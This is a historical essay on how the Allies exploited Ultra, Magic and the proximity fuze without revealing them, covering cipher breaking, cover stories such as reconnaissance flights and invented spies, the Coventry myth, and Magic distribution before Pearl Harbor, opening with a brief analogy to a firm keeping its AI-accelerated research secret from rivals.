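# Using a secret technological advantage without revealing it: Ultra, Magic and the proximity fuze

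## What the Allies kept secret, and why using it was risky

During the Second World War, Britain and the United States held technical advantages whose value depended heavily on Germany and Japan not knowing about them. Ultra was the Allied designation for intelligence from high-grade enemy ciphers, above all the German Enigma. Magic was the American name for intelligence from Japanese diplomatic ciphers. The proximity fuze was a small radio set in the nose of a shell that detonated the shell near its target. Every use of these advantages gave the enemy a chance to notice them. If a convoy was sunk in an empty stretch of sea, an Italian admiral might wonder how the British had found it, and if a shell failed to explode, the Germans might recover and study it. Allied commanders therefore had to decide repeatedly when a secret was worth risking. A company or state faces a version of the same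 problem if its AI systems speed up its own AI research and it would rather its rivals did not know.

### Enigma

Enigma was a family of rotor cipher machines that the German armed services used to scramble their radio messages. According to Gladwin's *Alan Turing, Enigma, and the Breaking of German Machine Ciphers*, the compact model weighed twenty-six pounds, light enough to use on land, at sea or in the air.

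*Solving the Enigma* (Wilcox, 2024), a history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the Enigma machine enciphered each letter. Pressing a key sent a current through a plugboard, which swapped some pairs of letters, and then through three wired wheels, called rotors, each of which replaced the letter with another. A reflecting plate sent the current back through the rotors by a different path and through the plugboard again, lighting a lamp that showed the enciphered letter. The rotors moved as the clerk typed, so the same letter came out differently from one keystroke to the next. Anyone with an identical machine set to the same starting position could type in the enciphered text and read the original from the lamps.

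The codebreakers therefore needed the starting position. German operators followed a list that specified each day which rotors to insert, in what order, how to set their outer rings and which letters to plug together. They then picked a new rotor position for every message. To "read Enigma" meant finding the day's settings anew each day, separately for each network that had its own list. Codebreakers called each set of daily settings a key, and a message they had turned back into readable text a decrypt.

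Polish mathematicians were the first to break Enigma. Marian Rejewski, whom Poland's cipher bureau hired in 1932, worked out the wiring of the rotors by calculation, with help from documents that a German cipher employee had sold to French intelligence. The Germans began each message by enciphering its three-letter rotor position twice. Rejewski's team used a machine called the bomba and a set of perforated sheets to work out the day's settings from those six enciphered letters, often within two hours. In 1938, the Germans began choosing their three rotors from a stock of five, and the Poles would have needed sixty linked copies of Enigma instead of six. In July 1939, with a German invasion looming, they gave the British and the French everything they had learned about Enigma.

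At Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, Alan Turing designed a successor that did not depend on the doubled letters. His bombe started from a crib, a guess at some words of the German text, and ran through the rotor positions, discarding those where the guess could not be right. Gordon Welchman added a board of cross-wiring that used the fact that if A is plugged to E, then E is plugged to A. The board cut the surviving positions from thousands to a few, which an analyst could test on a copy of the Enigma machine. Wilcox dates the first operational bombes to August 1940.

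At first, the Allies often read Enigma messages too late to use them. According to Codes and Ciphers' *The first breaks into Enigma in Bletchley Park*, a Polish and French team outside Paris made the first wartime break in January 1940, using sheets that Turing had brought from England. Peter Calvocoressi's *Top Secret Ultra*, as quoted by the blogger coolbert (2013), notes that the team did not solve the key for 26 October until 17 January. The team still read 8,440 messages before the fall of France shut it down.

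Hinsley (1992), in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War*, judges that Ultra made almost no difference to the fighting before the spring of 1941. Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and later wrote the official history of British intelligence. Decrypts were plentiful during the Norwegian campaign and the last phase of the battle in France, he says, but the British had neither secure procedures for passing them on nor the expertise to exploit them. He sees "no substance" in claims that Ultra helped in the Battle of Britain or against the threat of invasion. Finest Hour (2010), a journal of Churchill studies, describes a decrypt from September 1940, sent to Churchill, about rescue vessels for the planned German landing in England. This is compatible with Hinsley's verdict, since a decrypt could inform Churchill without changing what British forces did.

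### Purple and JN-25

Purple was the American nickname for a cipher machine that the Japanese Foreign Ministry introduced in February 1939 for its major embassies, including those in Washington, London and Moscow. According to NSA's *Red and Purple* (2021), US Army codebreakers had been reading messages enciphered on its predecessor, Red, for about two years. The switch to Purple caused what Bigelow, a US Army command historian, calls a "virtual blackout" in US intelligence on Japanese diplomacy.

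The Americans reconstructed the new Purple machine without ever having seen it, by exploiting two weaknesses. The machine enciphered six letters of the alphabet separately from the other twenty, and Japanese clerks often sent the same message in both Red and Purple, which gave the codebreakers a crib (known text to match against the Purple version). On 20 September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan, a young statistician, found the pattern that let the team break the cipher. According to the Marshall Foundation (2020), the team handed in its first two translations a week later, after eighteen months of work. The NSA credits an army officer, Leo Rosen, with finding in a supply catalogue the telephone switches that could imitate the machine's scrambling. Washington learned from Purple messages what Japan's diplomats knew and were told to say, but the Japanese navy's orders were not sent in Purple.

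Those went out in JN-25, the American name for the Japanese navy's main operational code, which used books instead of a machine. NSA's *JN-25* (2021) describes a codebook of about 27,500 entries and a second book of 300 pages, each holding 100 random five-digit numbers called additives. A clerk looked up the code group for a word, added the next additive to it digit by digit without carrying, and sent the result. To take an invented example, the code group 41706 and the additive 63821 would give 04527. An indicator in the message showed the receiver where in the second book to start subtracting. Because clerks kept reusing the same additives, a codebreaker with enough messages could line up those that shared a stretch of additives, strip the additives off and start guessing what the code groups meant.

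Breaking JN-25 was slow work because the Japanese navy kept changing it. The navy introduced a new codebook on 1 December 1940 and new additive books about six months later, again in August 1941, and again on 4 December 1941, three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. Each change forced the Americans to start almost from the beginning. By August 1941 they had recovered only about 2,000 code groups, mostly numerals and stock phrases. Even after pooling results with the British, they had too few to read the text, according to the NSA. JN-25 did not become a working source until the spring of 1942.

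### The proximity fuze

Before 1943 anti-aircraft gunners had to choose between two poor types of fuze. A contact fuze exploded only if the shell hit the aeroplane. A time fuze exploded after a set number of seconds, and a small error in the setting made the shell burst too far away to do damage. Inventors in several countries had long wanted a fuze that would sense the target, and German engineers had worked on one since the early 1930s, according to the wartime reports reprinted in the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*. The enemy knew the idea, but did not know that the Allies had built a fuze that survived being fired from a gun and could make it by the million.

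The fuze transmitted a continuous radio wave. The echo from an aircraft returned at a slightly different frequency because the shell and target were moving relative to each other (the Doppler effect), and the two waves combined to produce a low beat. The beat frequency is roughly 2vf/c, where v is the closing speed, f the transmitted frequency and c the speed of light. With illustrative values of 700 metres a second and 150 megahertz, it is 700 cycles a second, an audible tone. The beat grew stronger as the shell closed in. At about 70 feet, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *APL and the VT Fuze*, it was strong enough to trip an electronic switch, which discharged a condenser into a detonator.

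All of this had to fit into the nose of a shell and withstand an acceleration 20,000 times that of gravity and about 500 rotations a second (Howeth, 1963, *The Proximity Fuze*). British scientists had thought such a fuze could not be made during the war. In a test in January 1942, 52 per cent of the American fuzes worked, which the US Navy thought good enough to start pilot production. On 5 January 1943, the cruiser *Helena* became the first ship to shoot down a Japanese aircraft with one.

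| Secret | When it became usable | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| German air force Enigma | Read regularly from spring 1940, of real use from spring 1941 | Few |
| German naval Enigma | June 1941 | Atlantic U-boats unreadable from February to December 1942 |
| German army Enigma (North Africa) | September 1941 | Lost in December 1941, partly recovered in April 1942, read within about a day from June 1942 |
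| Purple | September 1940 | None before Pearl Harbor |
| JN-25 | Spring 1942 | Each new codebook or additive book |
| Proximity fuze | January 1943 at sea, December 1944 without restriction | None |

### How each secret could be lost

The Allies could lose access to a cipher even when the enemy suspected nothing, because armed forces change keys and codebooks as a routine precaution. They lost several sources this way, abruptly but seldom permanently. The Americans needed about eighteen months to recover from the change to Purple, and Bletchley needed ten to recover from the fourth rotor that the U-boats adopted in February 1942. The Allies were more afraid that an enemy who knew his cipher had been broken would redesign the system against the attack that had succeeded, rather than just issue new settings. Something like this had already happened in peacetime. In 1931 Herbert Yardley, who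 had run an American codebreaking bureau, published a book about its successes against Japan, and the embarrassed Foreign Ministry in Tokyo turned increasingly to cipher machines.

An enemy who recovered a single dud could copy the fuze or build a countermeasure. Copying it would probably have taken a long time, since even in the United States only one firm, Sylvania, managed to make the miniature radio valves in both the quality and the quantity required. Jamming was much easier. In *Proximity Fuse Jamming*, the radio engineer Winfield Salisbury recalls that Vannevar Bush, the head of American wartime research, and the physicist Alfred Loomis asked him to find out whether the fuze had a weakness before any enemy did. He built a transmitter whose signal varied at about the beat frequency the fuze was designed to detect. Test shells that had been bursting 30 to 40 feet above the ground now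 burst at about 4,000 feet. Salisbury's account of his own work is flattering, but a navy report from the end of the war also calls the army's fuzes "relatively vulnerable to enemy countermeasures", though no enemy had yet used any. The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, had reason to forbid firing the fuze wherever the enemy might recover one.

The enemy could also discover the two kinds of secret in different ways. Decrypts left no physical evidence, but the enemy could notice Allied ships and aircraft turning up in places they should not have known to go. A believable false explanation could account for that. It would not help once the enemy had a fuze to examine, so the only protection was to keep fuzes out of his reach.

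### When a secret is worth using

The choice can be put as a rule. Let G be what a commander gains now by acting on the secret, over and above what he could get without it. Let Δp be the *added* chance that acting leads the enemy to discover it, and V the value of everything the secret would still yield if it stayed safe. Then he should act if

G > Δp × V

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a decrypt gives the course of an enemy tanker, and sinking it is worth 8 units. The staff expect the source to yield another 200 units over the rest of the war. If bombers appear over the tanker without an obvious explanation, the staff put the added chance of discovery at 10 per cent. The expected loss is 20 units, more than twice the gain, so they should leave the tanker alone. Suppose instead that a reconnaissance aircraft first flies over, low enough for the crew to see it. This gives the enemy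 an ordinary explanation for the attack, so the added chance of discovery drops to 2 per cent and the expected loss to 4 units. The flight also gives the tanker some time to escape, which reduces the expected gain to 7 units, but this still exceeds the expected loss, so the attack should go ahead.

| | Gain now | Added chance of discovery | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cover story | 8 | 10% | 20 | Hold back |
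| Reconnaissance flight first | 7 | 2% | 4 | Attack |

The British did send such flights, and Wilcox even says they never acted on Ultra alone without first giving the Germans another explanation for the action.

The rule lays out the decision, but officers did not formally calculate it. The hardest number to estimate is V. Hinsley argues that without Ultra the Allies might have had to put off the invasion of Normandy until 1946, though he also warns that this sort of counterfactual history is difficult and even dubious. If he is even roughly right, V was enormous, and the decision depended on a very small probability that nobody could measure. If V is 10,000 in the example, even a 0.1 per cent chance of discovery means an expected loss of 10 units, more than the tanker is worth.

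V also changes over time, so formal models of timing let it vary from month to month. It shrinks as the war nears its end, or if the enemy is about to change his cipher anyway. A source that will last only another month can therefore be used freely. A loss that the codebreakers can repair within the year should also count for less than a permanent one.

But repeated use raises the risk. Fifty attacks that each carry a 2 per cent risk of discovery add up to a 64 per cent chance, if the risks are independent. They probably aren't, because the enemy may grow more suspicious each time. The first time an aircraft passes over a convoy before the bombers come, the enemy puts it down to bad luck, but by the twentieth time he may doubt that it is a coincidence.

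## Cover stories for attacks on Axis convoys and other targets

In the autumn of 1941, the German and Italian armies in North Africa depended on fuel, vehicles and ammunition shipped from Italy. The British could read much of the radio traffic about these sailings, some of it encrypted with Enigma and some with a Swedish-designed Hagelin machine used by the Italian navy. They often knew when a convoy would leave and what route it would take, but they needed an ordinary explanation for each attack so that the Italians would not suspect their ciphers.

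### The Duisburg convoy

On 7 November 1941, seven merchant ships left Naples with supplies for Libya, including 389 vehicles and about 17,000 tons of fuel in two tankers. Historians call them the Duisburg convoy, after the largest ship. The Italian navy escorted them with two heavy cruisers and ten destroyers. Gilbert (2011) explains in *Churchill and Intelligence* that decrypts had given the British the precise routes and timings of the convoys they sank that week. He does not name the Duisburg convoy, but the date fits.

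On the afternoon of 8 November, a Maryland reconnaissance bomber found the convoy. Force K, a squadron of two light cruisers and two destroyers under Captain William Agnew, sailed from Malta and caught up with it around midnight, about 135 nautical miles east of Syracuse. Agnew positioned his ships so that the moon silhouetted the convoy, aimed by radar and opened fire just before one o'clock. In about forty minutes, the squadron sank or set on fire all seven merchant ships and sank a destroyer. It suffered nothing worse than splinter damage to a funnel.

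Some writers say the decrypts prompted the Maryland's flight, while others treat the sighting as luck that happened to provide cover. Churchill worried at the time about a naval signal from Malta that gave details of the convoy. Stewart Menzies, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service, assured him that the signal was based on the aircraft's sighting, which "quite naturally corresponded with our Most Secret information". His answer fits both accounts, and in both the signal contained only what an airman could have seen, so neither an Italian listening in nor a British sailor reading it would have learned about the decrypts.

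Axis commanders found other explanations for the defeat. During the battle, the Italians thought torpedo bombers were attacking them. Afterwards the German naval attaché criticised Italian training for night fighting, and another German officer accused Admiral Bruno Brivonesi, who commanded the heavy cruisers, of incompetence. The Italian navy court-martialled Brivonesi and dismissed him, then reinstated him the following June. The Germans also pressed to have their own liaison officers at Italian naval headquarters. Much of the German criticism was fair. The Italian escorts could not counter British radar, and Brivonesi had not expected surface ships to attack at night. Because British skill did explain Force K's victory, it was easier to overlook the question of how Force K came to be there.

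The Italians responded by sending ships singly, in pairs and in small convoys from several ports at once. This did little good because the British were still reading the messages that arranged the new sailings.

Later that month, when a decrypt revealed that the tankers *Maritza* and *Procida* were carrying aircraft fuel to Benghazi, Churchill telegraphed Admiral Cunningham, the naval commander in the Mediterranean, to ask what he proposed to do about it. According to Gilbert, both ships were lost to British attack within twenty-four hours. That same week, Churchill warned General Auchinleck, who commanded the army in Egypt, to let nothing from the decrypts into the battle zone except as statements on the general's own authority, with "no trace of origin and not too close a coincidence".

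### Decoy patrols and the spy in Naples

Menzies's reply to Churchill and the regulations that the Allies later issued both document the practice of flying over a target before attacking it. Popular accounts of Ultra often describe further precautions. In one story, the British sent two or three extra patrols to search other stretches of sea, so that their own airmen would not wonder why a single flight found the convoy every time. The British had good reason to do this, since the Germans might capture and question an airman, but the usual versions of the story cite no wartime order or squadron record.

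The usual source for what the Axis made of the flights is a talk on Ultra that Hinsley gave at Cambridge in October 1993. The Axis supposedly believed that the Allies had some 400 submarines in the Mediterranean and a huge reconnaissance fleet on Malta, when there were only 25 submarines and at times as few as three aircraft. Hinsley knew the official records well, but these are round figures given half a century later. The aircraft figure is also evidence against the story that extra patrols were a regular practice, because when Malta had only three aircraft, one flight to the convoy and two or three decoys would have used them all.

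The best-known story concerns five supply ships that left Naples at a critical point in the African fighting. There was no time to arrange a sighting, so the decision went to Churchill, who approved the attack anyway. All five ships sank, and the Germans suspected a leak. The British then radioed congratulations to a fictitious spy in Naples, hoping that the Germans would read the message and start hunting for him. Some versions add that the Germans read the message and believed it.

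The Naples story became widely known in the 1970s, along with the rest of the Ultra secret. F. W. Winterbotham, who had supervised the distribution of Ultra, published *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. Deutsch writes in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret* that the book caused a more sweeping sensation than any earlier historical revelation. Winterbotham wrote largely from memory, and specialists later corrected many of his and his imitators' claims. The usual retellings of the Naples story give neither the date of the attack nor the text of the signal. The trick is believable, because Allied officers did invent reports from agents, but this use of it is an anecdote, and there is even less support for the claim that it fooled the Germans.

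### Five ways to disguise a decrypt

The fullest official list of these tricks comes from the early 1950s, when American officials were considering what intelligence they could share with foreign officers in NATO commands. It appears in *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a review of wartime practice written for USCIB, the board that oversaw American communications intelligence (COMINT). The review describes five methods.

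| Method | What officers did |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance first | Sent an aircraft or a patrol over the target before attacking it |
| Another source | Passed the fact on as a prisoner's statement, a sighting or an agent's report, genuine or invented |
| Lower-grade intercepts | Credited the fact to simpler enemy signals that gave less away if the enemy found out |
| Conclusions without sources | Put the conclusion in an intelligence summary with no hint of how anyone knew it |
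| Untraceable orders | Left out exact times, dates, places and names that only a decrypt could have supplied |

The British and Americans turned most of this into binding rules for the European and Mediterranean theatres in March 1944. Commanders could attack a specific target that Ultra had revealed only if they had also carried out suitable reconnaissance. Officers briefing pilots could give them only details that might have come from another source, such as an aerial photograph. Later American rules for intelligence from lower-grade ciphers also required the reconnaissance to come far enough ahead of the attack for the enemy to believe it had led to the attack.

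The 1944 rules also said that a "momentary tactical advantage" did not justify *any* risk to the source. Taken literally, this is stricter than the rule G > Δp × V, which allows a small risk if the gain is big enough, and it would have stopped many attacks, because even a reconnaissance flight sent as cover left some risk. In practice the rule probably served as a warning to commanders, who could judge an immediate gain against the tanks in front of them far more easily than Ultra's value to another army six months later.

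Lower-grade intercepts were especially useful as cover because the Germans already assumed that the Allies listened to their radio. The British called this work "Y". Y staff intercepted enemy signals, took bearings on the transmitters and studied the pattern of traffic, and they could learn a lot without breaking a difficult cipher. The Ultra officer at the US Ninth Air Force, whose report USCIB reprints, gives an example. Y staff noticed that whenever German jets were flying, ordinary fighters were also in the air well behind the front, for no obvious reason. Ultra showed that these fighters were protecting the jets' airfields during take-off and landing. The intelligence staff could then circulate this explanation as a guess based on the Y evidence. They did the same when bearings pointed to a small area with several airfields and Ultra identified the right one.

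These guesses had to be ones a good analyst could have made without Ultra. If Y had picked up nothing, the same guess would have looked like inside knowledge. The method therefore worked best when other evidence already suggested a conclusion and Ultra made it more precise.

Conclusions without sources had a different weakness, because readers could not check them. The Sixth Army Group in eastern France commanded an American and a French army, and Allied rules did not allow Ultra to be shared with the French. When something urgent came up, the American Ultra officers put together a roughly correct story from agents' reports and air reconnaissance and passed that on. More often, the French simply received the Army Group's estimates of enemy strength. The French put the German force opposite them at about four times the size of their own army, and the Americans put it at about a quarter. The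 American estimates were good, but the French protested indignantly for some six months before they began to trust them.

### The agent called Boniface

The British had faced a more serious form of this problem in the first years of the war, when they disguised all intelligence from high-grade ciphers as the work of secret agents. They called the invented agent Boniface, and Churchill liked the name enough to keep using it in telegrams. He hoped that a German who came across it would think it referred to a master spy. On 4 November 1942, as Rommel's army was breaking at El Alamein, he telegraphed to General Alexander, "Presume you have read all the Boniface."

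Message headings also disguised the source. In May 1941, Churchill arranged for General Wavell in Egypt to receive the full text of a decrypt instead of the usual paraphrase. Wavell knew the real source, but the message carried the prefix OL, for Orange Leonard, which according to Gilbert looked like the label on reports from an individual spy.

John Tiltman, a senior British codebreaker, later described to the American reviewers how officials reacted to such reports. Some knew the real source and used the information properly. Others had not been told the source but guessed it. They were a danger because Bletchley Park had no authority over people who were not supposed to know. A third group, whom Tiltman thought entirely unimaginative, took the reports at face value and threw them away as "the worthless product of untrustworthy scoundrels".

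The cover story therefore left officials who saw through it free to be careless with the secret, and led those who believed it to ignore some of the best intelligence of the war. In the terms of the rule, the disguise reduced Δp but also reduced G, because a commander gains nothing from a report he ignores. Tiltman was speaking from memory and gave no numbers, so it is hard to know how often this happened.

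The British dropped the practice by the end of 1943. USCIB attributes this to political reasons, which it does not explain, rather than to any failure of the cover. By then the Allies had a better arrangement for field commands, in which liaison officers told a short list of commanders the truth and made sure they followed the rules.

### Targets on land

After the German surrender, the US Army collected reports from officers who had handled Ultra at its field headquarters in Europe. The resulting study, now in the NSA's records, gives ten examples of how commanders used Ultra.

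In one case, a decrypt arrived early in the morning showing that the Germans had gathered a large number of vehicles in woods near Marburg, in western Germany. The chief of staff of the American tactical air command ordered a reconnaissance flight over a route that included the woods. The pilot reported a huge concentration of vehicles, and from then on everyone involved could truthfully say that a pilot had found the target. The command redirected a squadron of fighter-bombers that was already nearby. By the end of the day, the airmen claimed to have destroyed more than 400 vehicles, including tanks and armoured cars. Pilots' claims were often too high, but even half that number would have been a large German loss, and the cover story had required only one flight and a short delay.

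During the Normandy campaign, a captured German pilot said that his unit flew from a field near a town called Essay. An American intelligence officer who was not cleared for Ultra had heard only of an airfield at Lessay, and recommended bombing it. The Ultra officer at a higher headquarters knew from decrypts that the Germans had ploughed up Lessay and that a fighter group was using landing grounds at Essay and Lonrai. He could not tell the other officer this. Instead, the headquarters advised against bombing Lessay and sent an aircraft to photograph the area the prisoner had described. The photographs provided cover for attacking both landing grounds and also showed a third at Barville, which had not yet appeared in the decrypts. American aircraft attacked all three the next day.

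Photographs could not have provided cover for the American bombing of two ammunition factories in March 1945. The Allies already knew where the factories were, but had never thought them important enough to attack. Then the German commander in the west refused a request from one of his army groups for the factories' entire output, explaining that the two plants made all the medium howitzer ammunition for the Western Front. After the US Ninth Air Force read this message, its director of operations decided to level both factories, and bombers did so within hours.

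A photograph of a factory does not show what share of an army's shells it makes. If the Americans had bombed just those two plants, on the same day that a German general had described their importance by radio, the Germans might have connected the raid to his message. So the air force also bombed two or more similar targets nearby, which made the attack look like part of a general campaign against industry in the area. This is the best-documented case of decoys in the American reports. Crews risked their lives to bomb the extra targets, and people on the ground may have died at factories chosen mainly to hide the Americans' interest in the other two.

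Some attacks needed no cover story because they were routine. During one period, Allied aircraft bombed villages a dozen miles behind the German front every day. When a decrypt revealed that a German division was assembling in a particular village, the air staff could add the village to that day's targets, according to a wartime report that USCIB quotes. Wilcox may be right that the British always supplied another explanation first, but American airmen in Europe made exceptions.

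The reviewers at USCIB concluded that the wartime rules had been sound and practical, and had protected the source while allowing commanders to make the fullest use of it. But in the study held by the NSA, the officers who had to enforce the rules say their hardest job was to stop commanders from using Ultra directly without cover, and that the temptation was nearly irresistible at times. Daily reminders and directives from above did not fully solve the problem. One officer put up a poster that summarized the regulations in five precepts. It was also impossible to check every order and conversation at a busy headquarters.

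The survival of the secret is therefore weak evidence that the rules were working as written. The Germans may also have missed some attacks with poor cover stories because they were retreating, short of reconnaissance aircraft and inclined to blame spies.

### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed much of the centre of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. A common claim is that Churchill knew from Ultra that the city was the target and let the raid go ahead to protect the source. If true, this would be by far the most extreme case of holding back to protect Ultra.

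The claim goes back to Winterbotham's 1974 book. He wrote that Coventry was named in a decrypt on the afternoon of the raid, and that he telephoned the name to Churchill's office. Two popular authors, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson, soon told more dramatic versions, in which Churchill had days of warning and deliberately sacrificed the city.

The wartime evidence does not support this. A few days before the raid, Bletchley Park had read a message about a major operation called Moonlight Sonata, in which aircraft following radio beams would mark the target for the main force. The message did not identify Coventry in a form the British could understand, and the Air Staff thought London or the south-east the most likely target. A captured German airman mentioned Coventry and Birmingham, but he expected the attack slightly later, and his information did not come from a decrypt.

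On the afternoon of the raid, British radio monitors found that the German beams intersected over Coventry. This was the clearest warning the British had, and they could have acted on it without revealing that they were reading Enigma, because the Germans knew that anyone with a suitable receiver could pick up the beams. The British therefore did not face the choice between protecting Coventry and protecting the secret in the form that Cave Brown and Stevenson described.

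The British did not hold back their defences either. The RAF sent up more than a hundred fighters and bombed airfields in occupied France, and radio operators tried to jam the beams but used the wrong settings. The fighters achieved almost nothing because in 1940 they could seldom find a bomber in the dark. It is still debatable whether the authorities could have done more for the people of Coventry in the few hours after the monitors located the beams.

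Churchill's movements are also hard to reconcile with the story. His private secretaries recorded that he had set off that afternoon for a weekend in the country, read a message in the car about the coming raid, and told the driver to turn back because he thought the target was London. He sent some of his staff to a shelter and spent part of the evening on the roof of the Air Ministry, waiting for the bombers.

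## Who was told: Magic before Pearl Harbor and the Special Liaison Units

A commander could act on a decrypt only if someone had decided to let him see it. In 1941 the US Army and Navy let so few people read Magic that the commanders at Pearl Harbor, the US Pacific Fleet's base in Hawaii, were not among them when Japan attacked on 7 December. Later in the war, the British and Americans used a system that delivered decrypts to field headquarters every day while keeping the number of readers small.

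### Magic in 1941

A paper released by the CIA (1946) calls Magic the greatest source of intelligence on Japan's plans before Pearl Harbor. It explains that the army and navy kept distribution extremely limited to avoid alerting the Japanese. In Washington, the readers were the president, the secretaries of state, war and the navy, and a few senior officers. Couriers brought them the translations in locked pouches and usually took them away afterwards, which made it hard to compare a new message with those of the previous month.

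Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, did not regularly receive Magic. Kimmel could not get it from the navy's codebreakers at Pearl Harbor either. According to *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, they had orders to concentrate on Japanese naval systems and decrypted no diplomatic traffic. The navy's unit in the Philippines did read some diplomatic messages for local purposes. It forwarded everything it intercepted to Washington but sent nothing to Pearl Harbor.

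In the best-known message that Kimmel and Short did not see, sent on 24 September 1941, Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. The army translated this request, later nicknamed the "bomb plot" message, in early October. The two commanders also did not see the messages in which Tokyo gave its negotiators in Washington a deadline at the end of November.

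A joint committee of Congress published its report, *Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack*, in July 1946. USCIB reprints some of the majority's conclusions. The majority thought the services had apparently treated the fact that they had broken the Japanese codes as more important than the information they gained. It called this a "rather specious premise" and found that the premise had left many policy-making officials in Washington unaware of the most relevant intelligence about Japan. It recommended that commanders in future receive crucial intelligence with the best available estimate of its meaning.

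The majority also argued that officials could have protected the source by paraphrasing the messages. It pointed out that the services had already trusted many technicians, translators and clerks with the secret, so they could surely have trusted senior officials too. The comparison is not quite fair to the services in the case of Hawaii, because the clerks worked in guarded buildings in Washington, while Kimmel's copies would probably have travelled by radio, in a cipher that Japan might one day break.

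The rule G > Δp × V applies to sharing a secret as well as to acting on it. G is then what the new reader can do with the knowledge, and Δp is the added chance that he gives it away. If the committee was right, the services in 1941 thought hard about the risk of telling people the secret but too little about what those people could have done with it.

### Would wider distribution have changed the outcome?

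While the committee was still hearing evidence, TIME's *Pearl Harbor* claimed that Magic had given "ample warning" of the attack, but that senior officers had not been clever enough to see it. According to HistoryNet, however, the consensus today is that most readers of Magic could see that Japan was preparing for war, but no decrypt revealed exactly when or how the war would start, and nothing in Magic pointed to the attack.

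No decrypt gave the place and date of the attack, but the bomb plot message showed an unusual interest in where ships were moored at Pearl Harbor. Kimmel told the committee that he would have judged his situation very differently if he had seen such messages. He had an obvious reason to say so, since the attack had ended his career.

The commanders in Hawaii had received some warning without Magic. On 27 November, Washington told both of them that war might be close, and the navy described its message to Kimmel as a "war warning". Short guarded mainly against sabotage and had his aircraft parked close together, which made them easier to watch but also easier to bomb. He might have done the same even if he had seen the decrypts.

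Wider distribution could not have helped with messages that nobody had translated yet. *Was MAGIC Withheld from Kimmel and Short and, If So, Why?* explains that American listening stations picked up more messages than their radio links could carry to Washington, so some went by air mail or even ordinary mail. Very few people there could process them.

The navy's court of inquiry criticised Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations in Washington, for not passing on important information to Kimmel. The navy's chief lawyer reviewed the findings in the Navy Department's *Record of Proceedings of Pearl Harbor Court of Inquiry* (1944). He thought any causal link between Stark's failure and the disaster was "entirely speculative".

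Kimmel probably would not have learned from Magic that aircraft carriers were on their way. But with access to it, he and Short might have sent out more patrols or had more guns manned on a Sunday morning. Either precaution would have helped somewhat even if the two commanders had guessed wrong about where Japan would strike, but nobody can say how many ships or lives it would have saved.

### Churchill's list and the battle for Crete

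The British also tried at first to limit who saw the decrypts. In October 1940, Churchill complained to General Ismay, the head of his defence office, about the "vast congregation" of people studying Enigma decrypts. He thought the Air Ministry was the worst offender and marked several of its officials to be struck off the list. He also added a few names, including the heads of Fighter Command and Bomber Command, on condition that they told nobody under them and opened the boxes of decrypts themselves. Within three weeks, according to Gilbert, the government had fixed the number of recipients at thirty-one.

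Churchill continued to enforce the limits on who was told. In September 1941, he noticed that a summary about German fuel ships in the Mediterranean had gone to subsidiary headquarters in the Western Desert. He asked why anyone needed to know except the three commanders-in-chief, who "can give orders without giving reasons".

The battle for Crete in May 1941 showed what could go wrong when a commander received intelligence he could not use. Decrypts revealed German plans to land troops by parachute and glider, including at Maleme airfield. General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the defence, was not on the list. Churchill arranged for him to receive the texts, but the Secret Intelligence Service told him not to act on them without at least one other source. Gilbert says Freyberg had no other source and so did not concentrate his defences at Maleme. The Germans landed on 20 May and had driven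 the British off the island by the end of the month. Other historians argue that Freyberg misread the decrypts and expected the main attack to come by sea.

During the preparations, Churchill had suggested flying an officer to Crete to show Freyberg the decrypts in person. The officer would have to destroy them if his engine failed on the way, and Freyberg would give orders without explaining his full reasons. The Special Liaison Units (SLUs) did much the same job for the rest of the war, but received the decrypts by radio instead of carrying them by aircraft.

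### How an Ultra message reached a commander

Hut 3 was the section of Bletchley Park that handled German army and air force decrypts. It corrected and translated each message and decided which headquarters should receive it. An army usually received messages about its own front, while messages about wider German plans went to the army group above it. Hut 3 reported facts and left forecasting to others.

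This selection reduced the number of copies and kept the radio links clear, but it annoyed some recipients. In the NSA's copy of the American field review, an Ultra officer at a tactical air command complains that his general's local decisions depended on what was happening elsewhere. His deputy thought the service was more than adequate. Some Americans also misunderstood Hut 3's wording. When it reported that a fuel depot "disposed of" a certain quantity, it meant that the fuel was available, but they thought it was gone.

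A separate radio link carried the message to the field, in ciphers that only Ultra staff held. Large headquarters used Typex, a British cipher machine, with special settings. Armies and tactical air commands had to use one-time pads. A one-time pad is a block of random numbers that only the sender and the receiver have. The sender adds the numbers to the message, and both sides destroy the sheet after one use. Unlike the additives of JN-25, the numbers are never reused, so an enemy codebreaker has no two messages with the same numbers to compare.

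Clerks using a machine could handle at least three times as many messages as the same number using one-time pads, and they could more easily correct errors caused by bad weather. The British had introduced the rule that army headquarters must use pads in North Africa, where the Germans might overrun a headquarters and capture a machine. By 1944 this was much less likely, and clerks would have had time to remove or destroy the machines. Sometimes an army group's headquarters, which had a machine, was even closer to the front than an army's. The armies and air commands also needed their messages soonest, and one SLU officer recalled holding up important items there while his staff corrected errors.

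The SLU deciphered and logged messages and delivered them by hand, normally four times a day but immediately if they were urgent. At first, an army and its supporting air command sometimes shared one SLU. When their headquarters were many miles apart, an officer had to drive over to collect and return the messages, so he received only one delivery a day. According to the field review, some intelligence probably arrived too late to use.

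The recipient read the message in a locked room, a van or a guarded tent. He could not carry it outside the headquarters or discuss it with anyone not on the list. Afterwards, he or the SLU destroyed it. Headquarters below an army group could not keep original messages, and those closer to the enemy had fewer hours in which to destroy them.

Destroying the messages meant that a headquarters could not look up earlier intelligence. Most American Ultra officers therefore spent much of their working day keeping card indexes, notebooks and maps, though they used no more than 5 to 10 per cent of what they wrote down. They could have asked Hut 3 instead, but they nearly always needed the answer at once.

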